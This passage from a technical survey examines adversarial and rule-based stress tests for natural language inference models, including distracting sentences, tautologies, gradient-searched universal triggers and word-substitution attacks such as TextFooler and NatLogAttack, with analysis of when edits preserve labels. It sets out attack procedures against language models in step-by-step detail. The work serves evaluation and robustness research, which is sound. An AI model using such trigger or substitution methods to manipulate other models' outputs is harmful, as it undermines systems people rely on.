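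|---|---|
| Misleading amount of word overlap | 29 |
| Negative words | 13 |
| Missing real-world knowledge | 12 |
| Ambiguous item | 6 |
| Antonyms | 5 |
| Numbers | 4 |
| Premise much longer than hypothesis | 3 |
| Spelling or grammar | 3 |
| No clear cause | 26 |

They then wrote rules to generate many items for several of these types. Some rules append a phrase or misspell a word, while the antonym and number rules create new pairs that require an inference.

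For the antonym test, a program took each premise and hypothesis in MultiNLI's development data separately. It used the Lesk algorithm, which compares dictionary definitions with the surrounding words, to guess the intended sense of each adjective and noun. It then replaced the word with an antonym from WordNet. The original sentence became the premise and the altered one the hypothesis, and the label was always "contradiction". This gave 3,295 pairs.

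The number test takes its premises from AQuA-RAT, a collection of algebra word problems. Naik and colleagues kept about 2,500 simple sentences that contained a number and named a person, place or organisation. The first row of the table is a shortened version of one of their examples, and the other rows apply their rules to that sentence.

| Label | Rule | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
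| Entailment | Change the number and add "less than" or "more than" to match | Tim has 350 pounds of cement. | Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement. |
| Contradiction | Change the number | Tim has 350 pounds of cement. | Tim has 450 pounds of cement. |
| Contradiction | Keep the number and add "less than" or "more than" | Tim has 350 pounds of cement. | Tim has more than 350 pounds of cement. |
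| Neutral | Swap the two sentences of an entailment | Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement. | Tim has 350 pounds of cement. |

The rules produced 7,596 pairs. They are sound when the sentence states one exact quantity, but they can fail on other sentences. For example, "No player scored 40 points" does not entail "No player scored less than 50 points", because "no" reverses the direction of the inference.

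Three independent annotators judged 100 random items from each test. At least two of them agreed with the recorded label for 86% of the antonym items and 91% of the number items, which are the validity rates of the two sets. Similar shares were grammatical (87% and 92%).

Naik and colleagues give an example of an antonym swap that fails. In the sentence "They can change the tone of people's voice yes", the program changed "yes" to "no". Because "yes" is only a conversational tag here, the new sentence is an odd restatement of the original, not a contradiction.

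The rule works when the replaced word is central to the claim and applies to a single thing, as in "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold". Naik and colleagues list several situations in which it can fail, including statements about possibility, conjunctions, metaphors and wrongly guessed word senses. For example, "The talks may be short" and "The talks may be long" can both be true. Changing "hot" to "cold" in "The café sells hot and cold drinks" gives "The café sells cold and cold drinks", which is clumsy but still true of the same café.

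The four leading models that Naik and colleagues tested scored 70 to 74% on MultiNLI's familiar genres, but only 12 to 36% on the antonym items from those genres and 21 to 30% on the number items. Wrong labels cannot explain drops this large. Even if all the unconfirmed antonym labels (14%) were wrong and the best model had been marked wrong on every one of those items, its accuracy on the rest would be about 42%. Most errors on the antonym test were "entailment" answers, as one would expect from models that rely on shared words. Honda and Oka report 78% for GPT-4o on a mixture of all the stress tests.

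### Scale, control and repeated errors

Rules make it easy to generate many items. Once McCoy and colleagues had written their templates, they could produce another thousand items with almost no extra work. But more items from one template show little about how a model handles other sentence patterns. BERT's 16% on the non-entailment items for lexical overlap is the average of its scores on five templates, which were 0, 25, 18, 39 and 0%. Five different templates could have given a noticeably different average, however many items each one produced.

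Rules also let the builder control what differs between items, which makes errors easier to explain. Glockner and colleagues could relate accuracy to specific word pairs because only those words had changed. This is much harder with freely written items, where several things tend to change at once.

However, sentences generated from templates are often unnatural and repetitive. Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, show that this is still a problem. They wrote 8 to 12 templates for each of eight English sentence patterns and generated tens of thousands of items, using rules to assign the labels. For example, "The artist filled the gallery with vibrant paintings" entails that the gallery contained vibrant paintings and contradicts the claim that it had none. One author checked 100 items and confirmed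 94 of the labels. But the templates also produced "Even getting the robot to succeed was tough, let alone the knapsack", and many of the hypotheses differed by only a word. Some entailed hypotheses nearly repeated the premise, so a model could label them correctly using the shortcut that HANS was designed to expose.

Rule-based generation can cover only what someone can express as a rule. In Naik and colleagues' error analysis, missing real-world knowledge caused more errors than antonyms and numbers combined. They left real-world knowledge out of their tests because they saw no easy way to generate a large set of such items without human input. A suite of rule-based tests can therefore misrepresent which weaknesses matter most in ordinary use.

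A labeling mistake can also affect more items than in a hand-written set, because a bad rule spoils every item it is applied to rather than just one. If one HANS template had the wrong label, 1,000 items would be wrong, and a perfect model would lose 20 points on that part of the set. In Naik and colleagues' antonym test, a 14% error rate would mean about 460 wrong labels, many of which are likely to share a few causes.

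A random sample estimates the overall validity rate reasonably well, but it can easily miss a rule that fails only for certain words. On the antonym test, the 982 items that both the strongest and weakest of the four models got wrong contained 617 different antonym pairs, so a sample of 100 leaves most pairs unchecked. For their human study, McCoy and colleagues divided HANS into 114 categories, in some cases one for each verb, and took 20 items from each. This requires more judgements but is much more likely to reveal a faulty template or word.

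## Adding text to the premise or hypothesis

Replacing a word removes information that the label may have depended on. Another kind of rule leaves both sentences intact and adds text to one of them. The label can still change, depending on what the new text says and which sentence it is added to. The method comes from reading comprehension, a task in which a program answers a question about a passage by copying a few words from it.

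### A distracting sentence

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) adds one sentence to the end of passages from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In one passage, Nikola Tesla leaves for Prague in 1880, and the question asks which city he moved to that year. A suitable distracting sentence is "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". It repeats much of the question but is about a different man and year, so Prague is still the right answer.

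Jia and Liang produced such sentences in four steps:

1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with others that have similar word vectors.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as another place name.
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement.
4. Five crowd workers each correct the statement's grammar, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

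In the main test, the program then tried each surviving sentence on the target model and kept the one that lowered the model's score the most. The average F1 score of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. (F1 measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one, up to 100.) When the program picked a surviving sentence at random, without testing it on any model, the average fell to about 47.

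The added sentences rarely changed the correct answer. Jia and Liang read 100 items that had misled one of the models and found only one in which the new sentence offered a rival answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". People's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 with the randomly picked sentences. Models built after 2017 had the same weakness. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, report that RoBERTa's share of exactly correct answers fell from 85.8% to 61.5%.

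Naik and colleagues took the idea for their stress tests from this work, but gave three reasons against applying it to NLI unchanged:

- The added sentence may change the label.
- A fall in accuracy would not reveal what had confused the model.
- Each side of an NLI item is usually a single sentence, and an added sentence breaks that pattern.

The second reason is stronger for NLI than for reading comprehension. Jia and Liang could see that 96.6% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence, because the models had copied them from it. An NLI model outputs only a label, so researchers cannot trace its errors to the added text in this way. The first reason is the most serious, but it does not apply equally to every item.

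### What an added statement does to each label

Under strict logic, the effect of an addition is easy to derive. A premise *p* entails a hypothesis *h*, written $p\models h$, if *h* is true in every situation that makes *p* true. It contradicts *h* if $p\models\neg h$, and the item is neutral if neither holds. Let *a* be the added statement, and assume that when *a* is added to the premise, it does not contradict *p*.

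Adding *a* to the premise *p* gives the new premise $p\wedge a$ ("*p* and *a*"). Every situation that makes $p\wedge a$ true also makes *p* true, so a hypothesis that *p* entails or contradicts keeps its label. A neutral hypothesis may change label, because *a* can supply the missing information.

Adding *a* to the hypothesis produces $h\wedge a$, a stronger claim than *h*. A premise that rules out *h* also rules out $h\wedge a$, so contradictions remain contradictions. An entailment remains an entailment only if the premise also entails *a*. A neutral item cannot become an entailment, but it becomes a contradiction if *p* and *h* together rule out *a*.

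| Label of seed item | Statement added to the premise | Statement added to the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | Entailment if *p* entails *a*, contradiction if *p* rules out *a*, otherwise neutral |
| Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Neutral | Any label | Neutral, or contradiction if *p* and *h* together rule out *a* |

A short example shows each way the label can change:

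- **Neutral to entailment, through the premise.** "A man is eating lunch" leaves open whether "A man is eating soup". Adding "His lunch is a bowl of soup" to the premise settles it.
- **Entailment to neutral, through the hypothesis.** "A man is eating soup" entails "A man is eating", but it does not entail "A man is eating and it is raining".
- **Neutral to contradiction, through the hypothesis.** The premise is "Only one of the sisters Anna and Beth is asleep", and the hypothesis is "Anna is asleep". Adding "and Beth is asleep" makes the hypothesis false. The new clause would be neutral by itself, so comparing it with the premise alone would not reveal the problem.

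This also explains why Jia and Liang's method is fairly safe in its original setting. They added text only to the passage, and a passage that contains the answer is like a premise that entails it.

Adding text to a premise can change the label ordinary readers choose, even though in strict logic it cannot undo an entailment. Naik and colleagues quote a MultiNLI item whose premise describes a statue of John Knox, the Scottish church reformer, holding a Bible. The hypothesis is that Knox read the Bible, and the gold label is entailment. If "Knox never learned to read" were added to the premise, readers would choose contradiction instead. The original premise only made the hypothesis likely, which is enough for an NLI entailment label. Added text can also undo a contradiction that depends on the convention that premise and hypothesis describe the same event, because it can introduce a second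 person or event.

The choice between logical and everyday standards can change a score greatly. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) scored the same answers to 160 syllogisms twice, first by whether the argument was logically valid and then by whether it was believable. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 47.9 points lower for believability. Believability is not the same as an NLI label, but the gap suggests that deriving labels by logic is risky when the dataset's annotators used everyday judgement.

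One solution is to add text that determines a new label instead of trying to preserve the old one. Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018), in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, inserted invented birth and death dates after a person's name in the premise, then wrote a new hypothesis about one of the dates. For example, if the premise gives Emilia Clarke's dates as April 860 to November 920, the hypothesis "Emilia Clarke died in April" is a contradiction. Three models did no better than guessing until they had trained on such items. Kim, Malon and Kadav acknowledge that it is difficult to find other templates that affect meaning in a known way.

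Software can recompute the label after an edit if the sentences come from a formal logic program, which ordinary NLI sentences do not. *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (2022) does this after deleting sentences from the premise, which can remove an entailment or a contradiction.

### Adding a tautology

A tautology is a statement that is true in every situation. If *a* is a tautology, $p\wedge a$ is true exactly when *p* is, and $h\wedge a$ is true exactly when *h* is, so adding *a* to either sentence cannot change the label. Everyday judgements should not change either, because a tautology such as "true is true" adds no information.

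Naik and colleagues built three tests this way, besides their antonym and number tests. Each one edits every item in MultiNLI's development data:

- **Word overlap:** add "and true is true" to the hypothesis.
- **Negation:** add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis.
- **Length mismatch:** add "and true is true" five times to the premise.

The additions begin with "and", so the premise and hypothesis can each remain a single sentence. The table gives accuracy in percent on the familiar genres. The first row is Naik and colleagues' result for the model whose errors inspired the tests, and the other rows are from Aspillaga and colleagues. XLNet is another pretrained language model from the same period as BERT and RoBERTa.

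| Model | Unedited | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 |
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 |

Three annotators labelled samples of the edited items. Their labels matched the gold label on 91% of the word overlap items and 85% of the length mismatch items, which Naik and colleagues describe as similar to the agreement on ordinary MultiNLI data. Wrong labels therefore cannot explain most of the first model's drops of 27 and 26 points on these two tests. Naik and colleagues give no separate agreement figure for the negation test.

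### Inference or tolerance of strange input

Naik and colleagues acknowledge that people don't normally end sentences with phrases like "and true is true", citing the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect what people say to have a point. They respond that humans ignore such additions without any practice, so models should too. The agreement figures support the claim about humans. But a model that fails the test is not necessarily bad at inference, since it may have judged the same two sentences correctly before the addition.

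The three pretrained models lost 18 to 26 points when one tautology was added after the hypothesis, but only 2 to 3 when five were added after the premise, so strange text in general was not the problem. A possible reason is that an extra claim in the hypothesis normally turns an entailment into a neutral item unless the premise supports it. It is therefore sensible for a model to answer "neutral" when the hypothesis contains unfamiliar words that the premise doesn't address, but this rule fails here because "true is true" needs no support from the premise.

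Many of the errors fit this explanation. For five of the six models Naik and colleagues tested, including two simple baselines, wrong "neutral" answers made up 33 to 39% of the errors on unedited items but 74 to 86% on the word overlap test. BERT and XLNet also mostly mistook entailments for neutral items. The explanation does not cover RoBERTa, which mostly mistook neutral items for entailments.

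The names of the tests don't reliably identify what causes the errors. In the negation test, Naik and colleagues found more wrong "neutral" answers but no increase in wrong "contradiction" answers, which should have become more common if the word "not" were misleading models. They concluded that the added words cause errors mainly because they make the two sentences less alike.

Two later findings also cast doubt on that. Aspillaga and colleagues repeated the tautology up to five times in the hypothesis, and XLNet's accuracy rose with each repetition until it had nearly recovered, although repeating the words does not make the sentences more alike. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) tested a simple model that uses word overlap and negation words as clues. That model should have been easy to fool, but its accuracy did not fall much.

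The tautology tests therefore show more about how well a model tolerates irrelevant text than about any particular kind of reasoning. That tolerance is useful in a system that reads messy documents, but natural edits may expose errors more often. *FLUKE* (2025), which compares types of edit across several language tasks, found that linguistically valid changes exposed failures more often on average than corrupted text did. Its corrupted text had altered spelling or capital letters, so the comparison only partly applies to additions that are grammatical but irrelevant.

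A builder can separate the effect of odd text from that of irrelevant text by comparing tautologies with ordinary sentences on unrelated subjects. *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) allows this comparison because it takes its distracting sentences from Wikipedia, another reasoning dataset and a list of 22 hand-written tautologies.

### Universal triggers

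A tautology is safe because of its meaning, and a person chooses it without consulting a model. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, took the opposite approach and let a program search for whatever text caused the most errors. A universal trigger is a short string, a single word in their NLI experiments, that pushes a model towards a chosen label when added to almost any input. The program looks for the word *t* that minimises

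$$\mathbb{E}_{(p,h)}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde y,\,f(p,\,t;h))\big],$$

where $t;h$ is the hypothesis with *t* in front of it, $\tilde y$ is the label the attacker wants, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model favours that label.

Trying every word in the vocabulary on every item would be slow, so the search uses the model's gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in a word's vector. It starts by putting "the" before every hypothesis in a batch and computes the average gradient of the loss for that word. It then ranks each possible replacement *w* by

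$$(\mathbf{e}_w-\mathbf{e}_t)^\top\,\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_t}\mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ is a word's vector. This is a straight-line estimate of how much the loss would change, and the lowest value is best. The program tests the top candidates on the batch, keeps the best and repeats the process with new items.

Wallace and colleagues ran this search on SNLI using ESIM and Decomposable Attention together. They then tested the resulting words on a third model that the search had not used, a version of Decomposable Attention with different word vectors. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the words.

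| Gold label | Word added | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | *(none)* | 89.5 | 89.5 | 90.9 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Neutral | *(none)* | 84.6 | 79.7 | 83.0 |
| Neutral | sleeping | 6.1 | 15.8 | 28.9 |
| Contradiction | *(none)* | 86.3 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3 | 70.9 | 60.7 |

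Many of the triggers are also SNLI's annotation artifacts. "Nobody" has the strongest association with contradiction of any hypothesis word, and Decomposable Attention predicted "contradiction" for 99.4% of the entailment items that began with it. Effective triggers can also be found without the search. Wallace and colleagues took words with a strong statistical link to contradiction, and "no", "tv" and "naked" each reduced the same model's accuracy on entailments to below 4%.

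### Whether trigger words change the label

These accuracy figures are calculated using the old labels, and it is doubtful that those are still correct when the added word is negative. In one example from a later SNLI study, the premise describes a woman buying food from a street vendor, and the edited hypothesis reads "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside". This hypothesis is too garbled to have a clear label, because a reader could skip "nobody" and choose entailment, or take it as a clumsy denial and choose contradiction, as the model did.

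*Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein, 2020) examined this problem in fact checking, where a model classifies evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it or doing neither. Eight of the 18 strongest triggers were negative words such as "nothing" and "nowhere". On supported claims, triggers aimed at the answer "refuted" reduced a RoBERTa model's F1 from 94 to 6 on average. Atanasova and colleagues then changed the search to also favour words that kept the claim's meaning similar, as measured by another model. After this change, only one of the 18 strongest triggers was a negative word, and F1 in the same test fell only to 70. Much of the original effect had apparently come from triggers that changed the claim's meaning.

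Negation cannot be the whole explanation, because "championship" lowers accuracy almost as much as "nobody". Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, found that "sisters", a word found by random search, reduced accuracy on SNLI entailments from 91% to 0.6%. Such words do not negate anything. At most, a generous reader might treat them as an extra detail that the premise fails to support, which would justify answering "neutral" but not "contradiction".

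Contradictions provide the cleanest test because adding a detail to the hypothesis cannot make it compatible with the premise. If the premise rules out that someone is falling through the ionosphere, it also rules out that they are falling joyously. The errors that "joyously" causes on these items are therefore genuine, but they are much less common, and accuracy drops by only 13 to 25 points across the three models. This does not prove that changed labels caused the larger drops on the other items. Wallace and colleagues suggest another explanation. Models tend to predict "entailment" when the premise and hypothesis share words, and a fixed trigger cannot exploit this shortcut because it does not increase the overlap.

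In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, Verma and Agarwal (2024) generated triggers with ESIM, put them before SNLI hypotheses and tested ELECTRA-small, the model that Achard had used. As a control, they also tested it with random words from SNLI's vocabulary, such as "diners" and "road". The table gives the model's accuracy in percent.

| Gold label | No added word | Random word | Trigger |
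|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2 | 71.2 | 25.8 |
| Neutral | 86.7 | 84.0 | 25.8 |
| Contradiction | 91.1 | 91.6 | 83.6 |

The random words had the effect that logic predicts for an unsupported extra claim, since they did much harm only on the entailments and most of the new errors were "neutral" answers. Triggers caused a 64-point drop on the entailments and random words a 19-point drop, so about 45 points are due to the choice of word. Verma and Agarwal attribute the smaller effect on contradictions to the many giveaway words already in their hypotheses, which one extra word at the front seldom outweighs.

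### Retraining on added text

Verma and Agarwal then gave the model a little extra training on 6,000 items, half of them with triggers. Its accuracy on the trigger test rose to 88–92% for all three labels, with little loss on ordinary items. They conclude that the model had unlearned its misleading associations, but they did not test it on new triggers, so it may only have learned to ignore the ones it had seen.

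Earlier experiments are reason to take the second possibility seriously. Jia and Liang retrained a reading comprehension model on passages with distracting sentences, and its F1 on their test rose from 35 to 70. When they moved the distracting sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple NLI model on items ending in "and false is not true". It then scored 68.9% on the negation test, close to its 70.2% on ordinary items, but only 49.0% when the added statement was "green is not red".

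## Automatic attacks that replace words or paraphrase

The attacks in this section search for a separate edit to each item, replacing a few words or rephrasing a sentence until the target model's answer changes, whereas a universal trigger adds the same text to every item. The edited sentences usually read better than ones with a trigger or a tautology, but nobody checks the label while the search runs. The program relies on measures of similarity between words or sentences, and similarity of meaning is a poor guide to whether an NLI label still holds.

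### The parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, separate the parts of an attack so that researchers can compare them. For NLI they come to this:

- **Goal:** the model labelled the seed item correctly and now gives the edited item a different label.
- **Permitted edits:** for example, replacing a word with one of its near-synonyms.
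- **Constraints:** yes-or-no tests that every edited version must pass, such as a minimum similarity to the original sentence or no new grammatical errors.
- **Search method:** the order in which the program tries edits, usually guided by the model's answers so far.

The search method matters because there are too many combinations to try them all. With 50 possible replacements for each word, an eight-word hypothesis (the average length in SNLI) has about 46 trillion versions.

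If the program edits only the hypothesis, it looks for an $h'$ such that

$$f(p,h')\neq y^*(p,h)\quad\text{and}\quad C_i(h,h')=1\ \text{for every constraint } C_i.$$

This formula uses the constraints in place of the edited item's correct label, $y^*(p,h')$. These constraints usually compare the new hypothesis only with the old one, ignoring the premise.

### TextFooler on one item

The best-known attack of this kind is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, tested on SNLI and MultiNLI. One of their SNLI items has the premise "A child with wet hair is holding a butterfly decorated beach ball" and the hypothesis "The child is at the beach". The sensible label is neutral, since people also play with beach balls in gardens and pools. TextFooler edits the hypothesis as follows:

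1. It deletes each word in turn and queries the model on what remains. If $F_Y$ is the model's confidence in the correct label *Y*, the importance of word *w* in sentence *X* is $F_Y(X)-F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$, where $X_{\setminus w}$ is the sentence without *w*. If the deletion makes the model switch to another label, the program adds the rise in confidence in that label.
2. It sorts the words by importance and drops function words such as "the". This leaves "child" and "beach".
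3. For the more important of the two, it collects up to 50 words with the most similar word vectors. These vectors come from a set that researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
4. It keeps the candidates that are the same part of speech as the original word and that leave the sentence similar enough overall. A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each sentence into a vector for this comparison.
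5. It queries the model on each remaining version. If any version changes the answer, the program returns the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that most reduces the model's confidence and moves on to the next word.

The attack produced "The youngster is at the shore", which changed the answer of the target model, BERT. It replaced both nouns, so no replacement for the first one was enough by itself to change the answer. The label still looks right, because a child with a beach ball may or may not be at the shore.

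On 1,000 SNLI test items, this procedure reduced BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%. It changed 18.5% of the words in the hypothesis, or one or two words per item, and needed 60 queries on average. When Jin and colleagues chose the words to replace at random, accuracy fell only to 59.2%, so most of the effect depends on finding the words that most influence the model's prediction. Many of the errors were specific to BERT, since ESIM correctly labelled 54.6% of the altered items that caused them.

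To check the labels, two people classified a shuffled mix of 100 original SNLI items and their edited versions. Their labels for the two versions agreed in 85% of cases. The edits probably didn't cause all of the disagreement, since annotators often differ on unedited SNLI items too.

### Other ways to propose edits

TextFooler looks up near-synonyms without considering the rest of the sentence. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes its candidates from a language model that predicts which words fit a given position. It leaves the original word visible because, if it hid "cat" in "I like the cat", the language model would have no basis for ranking "cat" above "dog".

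A word that fits the context can still mean something different, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the proposed substitutes sometimes include antonyms. They removed antonyms in their sentiment tests but describe no such filter for NLI. In one of their MultiNLI examples, the hypothesis is that all of the rooms have balconies, and the attack changed the premise from "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies". The recorded label is contradiction, and the model's new answer was neutral. By strict logic, neutral is correct for both versions, because "some" and "many" are each compatible with "all". The contradiction label depends on readers taking "some" to mean "not all", and annotators would have to judge whether readers take "many" the same way.

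VL-Attack, introduced by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) in *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks*, can also insert and delete words. It uses the model's gradients to choose edits, so it needs access to the model's internals. The table compares its results on BERT with those of the other two attacks.

| Attack | Dataset | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Queries per item | Human label check |
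|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | SNLI | 89.4 | 4.0 | 60 | 85% had the same label as the seed item |
| TextFooler | MultiNLI | 85.1 | 9.6 | 78 | – |
| BERT-Attack | SNLI | 89.4 | 7.4 | 16 | – |
| BERT-Attack | MultiNLI | 85.1 | 7.9 | 19 | 70% matched the recorded label |
| VL-Attack | MultiNLI | 85.1 | 5.3 | Uses gradients | 77% had the same label as the seed item |

The TextFooler and BERT-Attack accuracies are for edits to the hypothesis. Premises were harder to attack with both programs. For example, BERT's accuracy on SNLI was 16.1% after BERT-Attack edited the premise.

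The majority of three judges matched the recorded label on 90% of unedited MultiNLI items, compared with the 70% in the table for edited ones. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the words that premise and hypothesis share, which make edited pairs hard for people to judge. A simpler explanation is that many of the edits changed the correct label. Even so, invalid labels cannot account for most of BERT's errors. If 30% of the successful edits were invalid and the program undid them, BERT's accuracy would be about 31% instead of 7.9%.

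Some of VL-Attack's examples look doubtful. In one, the premise mentions the casket of St. Francis Xavier's relics in a church, and the original hypothesis is that the relics were never "recovered". VL-Attack changed this to never "recapture" (sic) and kept the label "contradiction", but the model predicted "neutral". That prediction is at least defensible, because a church can hold relics that nobody had to recapture.

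Other attacks rewrite the whole sentence. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a program, SCPN, to paraphrase a sentence in a requested grammatical form. The training data were millions of English sentences paired with versions that another program had translated from Czech, and a parser labelled the grammatical structure of each one. At test time, SCPN produced paraphrases in ten randomly chosen forms, and a filter removed the nonsensical ones. The attack succeeded if the model under attack got any of the remaining paraphrases wrong.

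Iyyer and colleagues tested SCPN on SICK, an NLI dataset of short, simple sentences, changing only the first sentence of each pair. SCPN's paraphrases caused errors on 33.8% of the items, compared with 20.4% for translation into Czech and back. Crowd workers confirmed the original label for 77.7% of SCPN's successful paraphrases and 81.0% of those from back-translation. Changing the grammar therefore exposed more errors than back-translation, but the share of doubtful labels was about the same as with word replacement.

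*Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) turns individual attacks into reusable rules called SEARs. A program paraphrases sentences by translating them into Portuguese and French and back, and collects the paraphrases that change the model's answer. It generalises each change into a rule, such as replacing "What is" with "What's". It then discards rules that preserve the meaning less than 90% of the time and selects a small set that covers many different errors. A person then decides which of these rules reveal real faults.

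Changing "color" to "colour" made 2.2% of the correct answers wrong in a model that answers questions about images. Ribeiro and colleagues tested question answering and sentiment analysis, not NLI. For NLI, their approach would have the same advantage as hand-designed rules, but the 90% threshold would still allow rules that are wrong for one sentence in ten.

### Why similar meaning does not secure the label

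Jin and colleagues give an example of a reasonable-looking replacement that changes the correct label. The premise is that a kid with a red hat is running, and the hypothesis "a kid is running" is an entailment. If the program replaces "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis, the label becomes neutral, because the kid may be a boy. The same replacement would be harmless in sentiment analysis, because a film review would express the same opinion after the change.

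Near-synonyms cause the same problem when one is slightly more specific. "A man is running" follows from a premise about a man jogging, but "A man is sprinting" does not, even though the two hypotheses are close in meaning.

Raising the similarity threshold cannot fully solve this, because similarity is symmetric and entailment is not. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

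$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert},$$

which has the same value if **u** and **v** change places. It therefore gives the same score to replacing "kid" with "girl" as to replacing "girl" with "kid". Only the first of these can turn the entailment in Jin and colleagues' example into a neutral item. Going from "girl" to "kid" makes the hypothesis more general, and whatever entails that a girl is running also entails that a kid is.

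Comparing whole sentences does not help much either, at least with the encoder that TextFooler uses. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence-similarity check, BERT's accuracy under attack on SNLI fell only from 4.0% to 3.6%, and the average similarity score from 0.45 to 0.44. They explain that the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in short sentences.

### When a replaced hypothesis keeps its label

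The conditions for a safe replacement follow from the definitions of the labels. Let $h^*$ be the hypothesis that replaces *h*, with the premise *p* unchanged. As before, $p\models h$ means that *p* entails *h*, and this derivation uses strict logic.

**Entailment.** If $p\models h$ and $h\models h^*$, then $p\models h^*$, because entailment is transitive. The new hypothesis $h^*$ must be equivalent to the old one or weaker.

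**Contradiction.** Suppose $p\models\neg h$. If $h^*\models h$, then $h^*$ is false whenever $h$ is false, so $\neg h\models\neg h^*$ and therefore $p\models\neg h^*$. Here the new hypothesis must be equivalent to $h$ or stronger.

**Neutral.** Suppose *p* entails neither *h* nor $\neg h$. Each direction of implication now gives only half of what is needed:

- If $h^*\models h$, the premise cannot entail $h^*$, since it would then entail *h* as well. But it may rule out $h^*$.
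- If $h\models h^*$, the premise cannot rule out $h^*$, since it would then rule out *h* as well. But it may entail $h^*$.

If both implications hold, the two hypotheses are equivalent and the item stays neutral. If only one holds, someone has to compare the new hypothesis with the premise. The example below shows both ways a neutral item can stop being neutral. The premise is "The man's drink is cold".

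| Hypothesis | Relation to the seed hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The man's drink is coffee. | Seed hypothesis | Neutral |
| The man's drink is hot coffee. | Stronger | Contradiction |
| The man's drink is a liquid. | Weaker | Entailment |

These conditions guarantee that an edit preserves the label, but some edits that don't meet them preserve it too. If the premise is that a girl is running, replacing "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis preserves the entailment. A program that compares only the original and edited hypotheses would reject this edit unnecessarily.

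The conditions also apply to whole sentences, not to single words, so an attack that uses them has to work out how each word contributes to its sentence. A more specific word usually makes a sentence stronger, but a negative word can reverse this. "No kid is running" entails "No girl is running", so changing "kid" to "girl" weakens the claim.

### NatLogAttack

Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *NatLogAttack*, do this with natural logic, a method for working out how changing a word affects the meaning of the whole sentence. In an "upward" position, replacing a word with a more general one produces a weaker sentence, meaning one that the original entails. In a "downward" position, such as after "not" or that of "kids" in "all the kids", a more specific word does this instead. For example, "All the kids run" entails "All the boys run".

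NatLogAttack starts from the label the edited item should have and looks up the logical relation between $h^*$ and *h* that would give that label. A parser then determines what kind of change to each word would produce that relation, given the word's position. WordNet supplies synonyms and more general, more specific or mutually exclusive words. The program can also add or delete adjectives, adverbs and prepositional phrases. A small language model ranks the results by fluency, and the program tries up to 100 of them on the target model. If none succeeds, it starts another round from the version for which the model's confidence in the correct label was lowest, with at most 500 attempts in total.

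The table compares Zheng and Zhu's conditions with the requirements of strict logic. The first three rows show edits that preserve the label, and the others show edits that change it.

| Old label → intended label | Condition in NatLogAttack | Is the intended label guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment → entailment | $h\models h^*$ | Yes |
| Contradiction → contradiction | $h^*\models h$ | Yes |
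| Neutral → neutral | $h^*\models h$ | Only if $h$ and $h^*$ are equivalent |
| Entailment → contradiction | $h\models\neg h^*$ | Yes |
| Entailment → neutral | $h$ entails neither $h^*$ nor $\neg h^*$ | No |
| Contradiction → entailment | $\neg h^*\models h$ | Yes |

The condition for keeping a neutral label allows the change from "coffee" to "hot coffee" in the example above, which produces a contradiction. The condition for turning entailment into neutral can also give the wrong label, because the premise can contain more information than the original hypothesis. For example, if the premise says that a girl is running, changing the hypothesis from "A kid is running" to "A girl is running" adds a detail that the premise already contains, so the label is still entailment.

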